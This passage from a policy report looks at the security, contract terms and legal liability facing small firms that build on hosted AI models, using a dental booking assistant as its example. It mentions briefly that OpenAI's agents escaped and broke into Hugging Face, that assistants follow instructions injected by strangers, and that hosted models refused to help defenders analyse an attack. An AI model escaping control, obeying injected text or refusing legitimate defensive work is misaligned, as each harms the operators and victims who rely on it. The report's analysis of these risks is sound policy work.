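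Some customers also ask for zero data retention, meaning the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. For the booking firm, this reduces what an intruder at the provider could learn about patients. It should have little effect on refusals or on classifiers that run while the model is answering.

Deleting conversations makes later investigations harder. Anthropic could search eleven months of contractors' conversations for dangerous biology only because it had kept them. Abuse spread over many conversations is also harder to recognise without a record of the earlier ones. A provider can still record the time, size and cost of each request, which would be enough to notice the kind of theft METR suffered, but it might miss a thief who sends a few harmful requests a day.

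The trade seems worthwhile for patient records, because the text is sensitive and the firm's normal use is easy to describe. It makes less sense for an account with special cyber access, where the content of past requests may be the only way to find out what a thief did.

### What stricter defaults would cost

Most of the protections that transfer well are settings a customer has to find and turn on. Google's experience with Maps keys suggests that many customers never will, including some with large security teams. Turning the settings on for everyone would address this, but it would create other problems for customers.

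In a post objecting to compulsory caps, Donald asks, "Why can't google cloud / ai just charge us and let us pay?" The objection is reasonable, because a start-up whose product becomes popular overnight might reach its cap, and its new users would see only an error message. A company that sells an AI product may lose all its income while the model is off.

Still, leaving a customer without a cap is the worse mistake. A customer who reaches a cap finds out quickly and can usually ask for more. Without one, the customer may first learn of the spending from a bank charge. In the forum thread where zanbezi posted, a small Korean start-up wrote that it would not survive a charge of more than $67,000 that had built up in 19 hours.

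A better default cap would be based on the customer's recent use of the model and ignore its spending on hosting. If the cap were ten times the usual monthly bill, the start-up that normally spent $180 would have had a limit of $1,800, and the thief would have taken about 98% less. Few honest firms increase their use tenfold in a month, and those that do could confirm a higher limit with a second authentication factor, so a thief with only the key couldn't raise it.

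Restricting each new key to one service takes even less work. Some old programs stop working until somebody replaces their keys, but a firm has to do this only once. Replacing all permanent keys with short-lived credentials would be harder for small firms, because some of their programs have no identity that a provider could check. For now, providers could make short-lived credentials the first option during set-up and keep permanent keys for customers who need them.

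Stricter content safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections could do this even to work that had little to do with cybersecurity, and it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. When the monitor pauses an action, a ChatGPT user may get a chance to review it, but a task running through the API stops. To the booking firm, the assistant would appear to have failed in the middle of a conversation.

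Defenders lose the most from these mistakes, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to help it analyse an attack. Special access reduces the problem for approved organisations, but a small security consultancy may wait longer for approval than a bank. Each approved organisation also adds an account worth stealing. Providers can reduce that risk by requiring short-lived credentials and fixed internet addresses for these accounts. These requirements would burden a dental software firm, but a security-testing organisation should be able to meet them.

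## What contracts and laws require of providers and small deployers

Providers leave most protective settings to the customer, and their contracts make the customer bear most of the loss when a setting is wrong.

### What customers agree to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes a customer responsible for all activity under its account and for the resulting fees, and requires it to tell Anthropic promptly if it believes someone has compromised the account. OpenAI (2026) places much the same duties on US government customers. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, fees under OpenAI's ordinary business agreement are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise. Google's cloud agreement (2026) makes the customer responsible for the security of its API keys and for any use of its account. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) applies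 that agreement to payment disputes over Gemini. None of these clauses makes an exception for usage by a thief.

A customer who could prove that the provider was partly at fault would still recover little. Google's general API terms (Google, 2021) limit its liability to what the customer paid for the API in the previous six months. For the start-up that usually spent $180 a month and received a bill for $82,314, that would be at most $1,080. Anthropic and OpenAI set the limit at twelve months' payments. These limits do little to reduce what the customer owes. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, since replaced, expressly excluded payment obligations from its limit. Anthropic's limit covers damages owed by either side, but probably not usage fees, which are a price rather than damages. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action, so small firms with similar bills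 could not sue as a class.

The contracts differ more on harm to outsiders. All three companies require customers to indemnify them (pay their legal costs and damages) for some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's clause covers violations by the customer or its users, which arguably excludes violations by a thief. Google's covers misuse by a business customer or its end users. OpenAI's 2025 wording was broader, covering any use that violated the agreement, whoever was responsible, and any claim related to the customer's application. It seems to cover a claim over an assistant that had followed an injected instruction. Neither Anthropic's limit on liability nor OpenAI's applied to these indemnities, so a small firm could in principle owe far more than it had paid for the model.

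Customers are also responsible for what their agents do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its agentic features responsible for the agents' actions and for oversight that suits the task. Google makes the developer "solely responsible" for the actions of its agentic services and for the decision to connect them to other systems. Neither clause has an exception for prompt injection, even though the model's tendency to follow instructions in text from strangers is partly the provider's problem.

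Google's 2021 terms require customers to keep their credentials confidential, but Google was telling developers to put Maps keys in public web pages. A customer billed through such a key could reasonably argue that Google cannot rely on a rule it told customers to break.

### What happens to the bill in practice

Google's support staff sometimes apply the contract strictly. According to the forum thread *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, support told a customer with a $6,909 bill for requests they had not made that usage counted as "valid" unless Google's own error had caused it. Tom's Hardware reported that Google's representative cited the company's "shared responsibility model" to the start-up with the $82,314 bill and indicated that the charges would probably stand.

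An attacker found an application that Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, had published months earlier through Google's AI Studio, and sent more than 60,000 requests through it. The attacker never had to see the API key, because Google's software attached it to each request. Davies had set a budget alert of about $7 and woke up to a bill of about $18,400. His account had a $2,000 spending cap, but when the attacker's requests pushed spending past $1,000, Google automatically moved the account to a tier with a cap of at least $20,000. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Google seems to have waived the charge and that Davies's bank credited back the payments that had gone through.

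Refunds therefore seem to be at the provider's discretion. The known cases come from customers who complained in public, so they cannot show how often Google waives a bill.

### Who has to report a breach

OpenAI (2025) promises in its data processing addendum to notify a customer "without undue delay" after learning of a breach of personal data that OpenAI or its suppliers process for the customer. The promise would not cover a key stolen from the customer's own server, or a break-in at OpenAI that exposed only business secrets.

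If OpenAI lost patients' messages from the dental booking firm, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would require OpenAI to tell the booking firm, and the booking firm to tell the dental practices. Each practice would then normally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to inform its regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put patients at risk. The booking firm therefore needs an up-to-date contact at all 200 practices.

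### Shared responsibility and a firm of five

Cloud companies use "shared responsibility" to mean that they secure their own infrastructure and the customer secures what it builds on top. Zhou and colleagues similarly divide responsibility for hosted models, assigning the model and metering to the provider and the prompts and tools to the developer. The table compares the usual division with what a five-person firm could realistically do.

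| Task | Who has the duty | What five people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model and its servers | Provider | Ask for an audit report |
| Keep API keys secret | Customer | Keep them on the server and restrict their use |
| Decide what an agent may access | Customer | Do this well, since they know the work |
| Supervise an agent's actions | Customer | Approve risky actions, but not read every conversation |
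| Notice unusual spending | Customer, under the fee clauses | Set a cap, but not watch the account overnight |
| Choose safe defaults | Nobody, under these contracts | Change the settings they know about |

The division works well for permissions, which depend on each firm's own work, but badly for spending. The tyre shop's owner was responsible for noticing the theft, but only Google had the information in time. The owner waited ten hours for billing data to appear, and the only alert came two hours after the attack, according to *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*.

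### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses one. The booking firm is therefore the provider of its assistant, the dental practices are the deployers, and the company that trained the model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

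The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on their models information about what the models can and cannot do. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The article is aimed at threats such as stolen weights and does not mention customers' API keys or spending caps.

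The booking firm's duties under the Act depend mainly on whether its assistant counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Moving a routine appointment is not on the list, so the firm's main duty is to make sure patients know they are dealing with a machine. If the assistant began deciding which emergency patients should be seen first, it might count as high-risk.

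A high-risk system must resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its behaviour or output, which is the closest the Act comes to a rule against prompt injection. Deployers of such systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

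A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a separate test for general-purpose models, under which a firm that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on old patient conversations would use a tiny fraction of that. Removing a model's refusal training would too, so computing power is a poor measure of how much danger a modification adds.

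The EU AI Act gives small firms simpler paperwork and lower fines. For most violations, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €30,000. The Act does not lower the security standard for a small firm's high-risk system. The GDPR also requires firms of any size to secure patient data appropriately, although it lets them take cost into account.

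### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers have to ship products with secure default settings, provide security updates and give researchers a way to report flaws. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, the duty to report actively exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Small firms must meet that deadline too, but authorities cannot fine them for missing it.

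How the Act applies to AI depends on how the firm delivers its product. If the booking firm sold an app that practices install, the Act would cover the app, any model the firm packaged with it, and any server software the firm had built that the app needed to work. The Act probably would not cover a model that someone else hosts, though the firm would still have to consider the risks of relying on it. The Act generally does not cover a service that practices use only through a web browser.

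These rules address some of the failures in the 2026 cases more directly than the AI Act does. A company selling a coding assistant in the EU would find it hard to justify going 39 days without answering a researcher's report, as Cline did. The rules are lighter for non-commercial open-source projects, which many small firms also depend on.

### The UK's voluntary code

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. Two of its provisions directly address small deployers' problems. An AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and a developer that offers an API should apply controls against attacks through that API, such as rate limits.

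The accompanying implementation guide works through examples, including a chatbot built on an outside provider's model. A small organisation can start from the example closest to its own product, which makes the guide more useful to it than the principles alone. But a firm of five would still have to turn a long document into a short list of jobs. The most valuable jobs would be limiting the agent's permissions, protecting its keys and naming someone to handle warnings.

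### Three American proposals

The United States has no comparable federal AI law, but its rules on health data still apply to a firm that handles dental records. OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Google's API terms both forbid customers from sending protected health information without a special agreement.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals target the companies that develop frontier models. They would affect the booking firm mainly by limiting which models it could buy, and would do little about how it stores its keys.

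The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents seems to be the kind of case this provision is meant to cover. The provision applies less clearly when a thief uses a stolen key to attack a hospital, because the thief intended the attack. Prompt injection falls between the two. The attacker intended the harm but neither the developer nor the deployer did, so liability would depend on whose intention counts.

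### Who should bear the loss?

The case for charging the provider draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the loss from an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 100,000 small customers, one in 1,000 has a key stolen each year, and each theft costs $10,000. The expected yearly loss is $10 per customer, or $1 million in total. If finding and setting a spending cap takes $100 worth of an employee's time, a sensible customer won't bother, even if it has to pay for any theft. But suppose the provider can prevent most of the losses by building a safe default for $200,000, or $2 per customer. It would build the default if it had to pay for the thefts.

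US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud. A similar rule for model keys would give providers a reason to notice when an account that is normally billed $180 a month runs up thousands of dollars in charges in an hour.

The main difficulty is that a provider cannot easily tell whether charges came from a stolen key or from the customer's own use. A firm whose own faulty program ran all weekend could blame a thief, and a dishonest one could sell its key and then report it stolen. Firms would also have less reason to protect their keys. Google can also point out that its website warned customers about unauthorised use when they created an unrestricted key, as Leon acknowledges. Card companies face the same problems and manage them by investigating claims, so the objection justifies leaving the customer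 with a modest share of the loss, but not all of it.

The argument for making the deployer pay is stronger when an agent does harm through its tools. The booking firm decided to connect the assistant to 200 calendars, and only the firm knows which actions the assistant needs. If OpenAI had to pay whenever a customer's agent cancelled the wrong appointments, it would have to inspect every customer's code or forbid useful tools.

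But a small firm cannot pay for a large disaster. A firm with $50,000 in assets has no more to lose from a $5 million claim than from a $50,000 one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to take care. If a disaster does happen, the victims' losses go mostly uncompensated. A negligence rule like the one Varian suggests has the same problem. It also requires a court to decide what reasonable care means for a firm of five people, and the UK code would be a sensible place to start.

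The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will fill only part of this gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Poor security can make a product defective, and a maker cannot use its contract to escape liability to an injured person. But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. A firm could not use the directive to recover charges run up on a stolen API key, and a patient whose records had leaked without further harm would probably get nothing.

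Insurance could pay victims when the deployer can't. An insurer can also require precautions, such as spending caps and multi-factor login, before it sells a policy. It sees claims from many firms, so it can learn which precautions work.

Insurers' main difficulty is that small firms share the same suppliers. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms has a 0.5% yearly risk of a break-in that costs $100,000. If break-ins are independent, the insurer pays for about five a year, or $500,000, and for more than ten in only about one year in 70. If the whole risk comes from one shared gateway, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a year when the gateway fails. It would have to hold far more money in reserve, limit its cover for shared suppliers or charge much more. The LiteLLM compromise in March, which may have exposed credentials at more than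 2,500 organisations, suggests that this risk is real.
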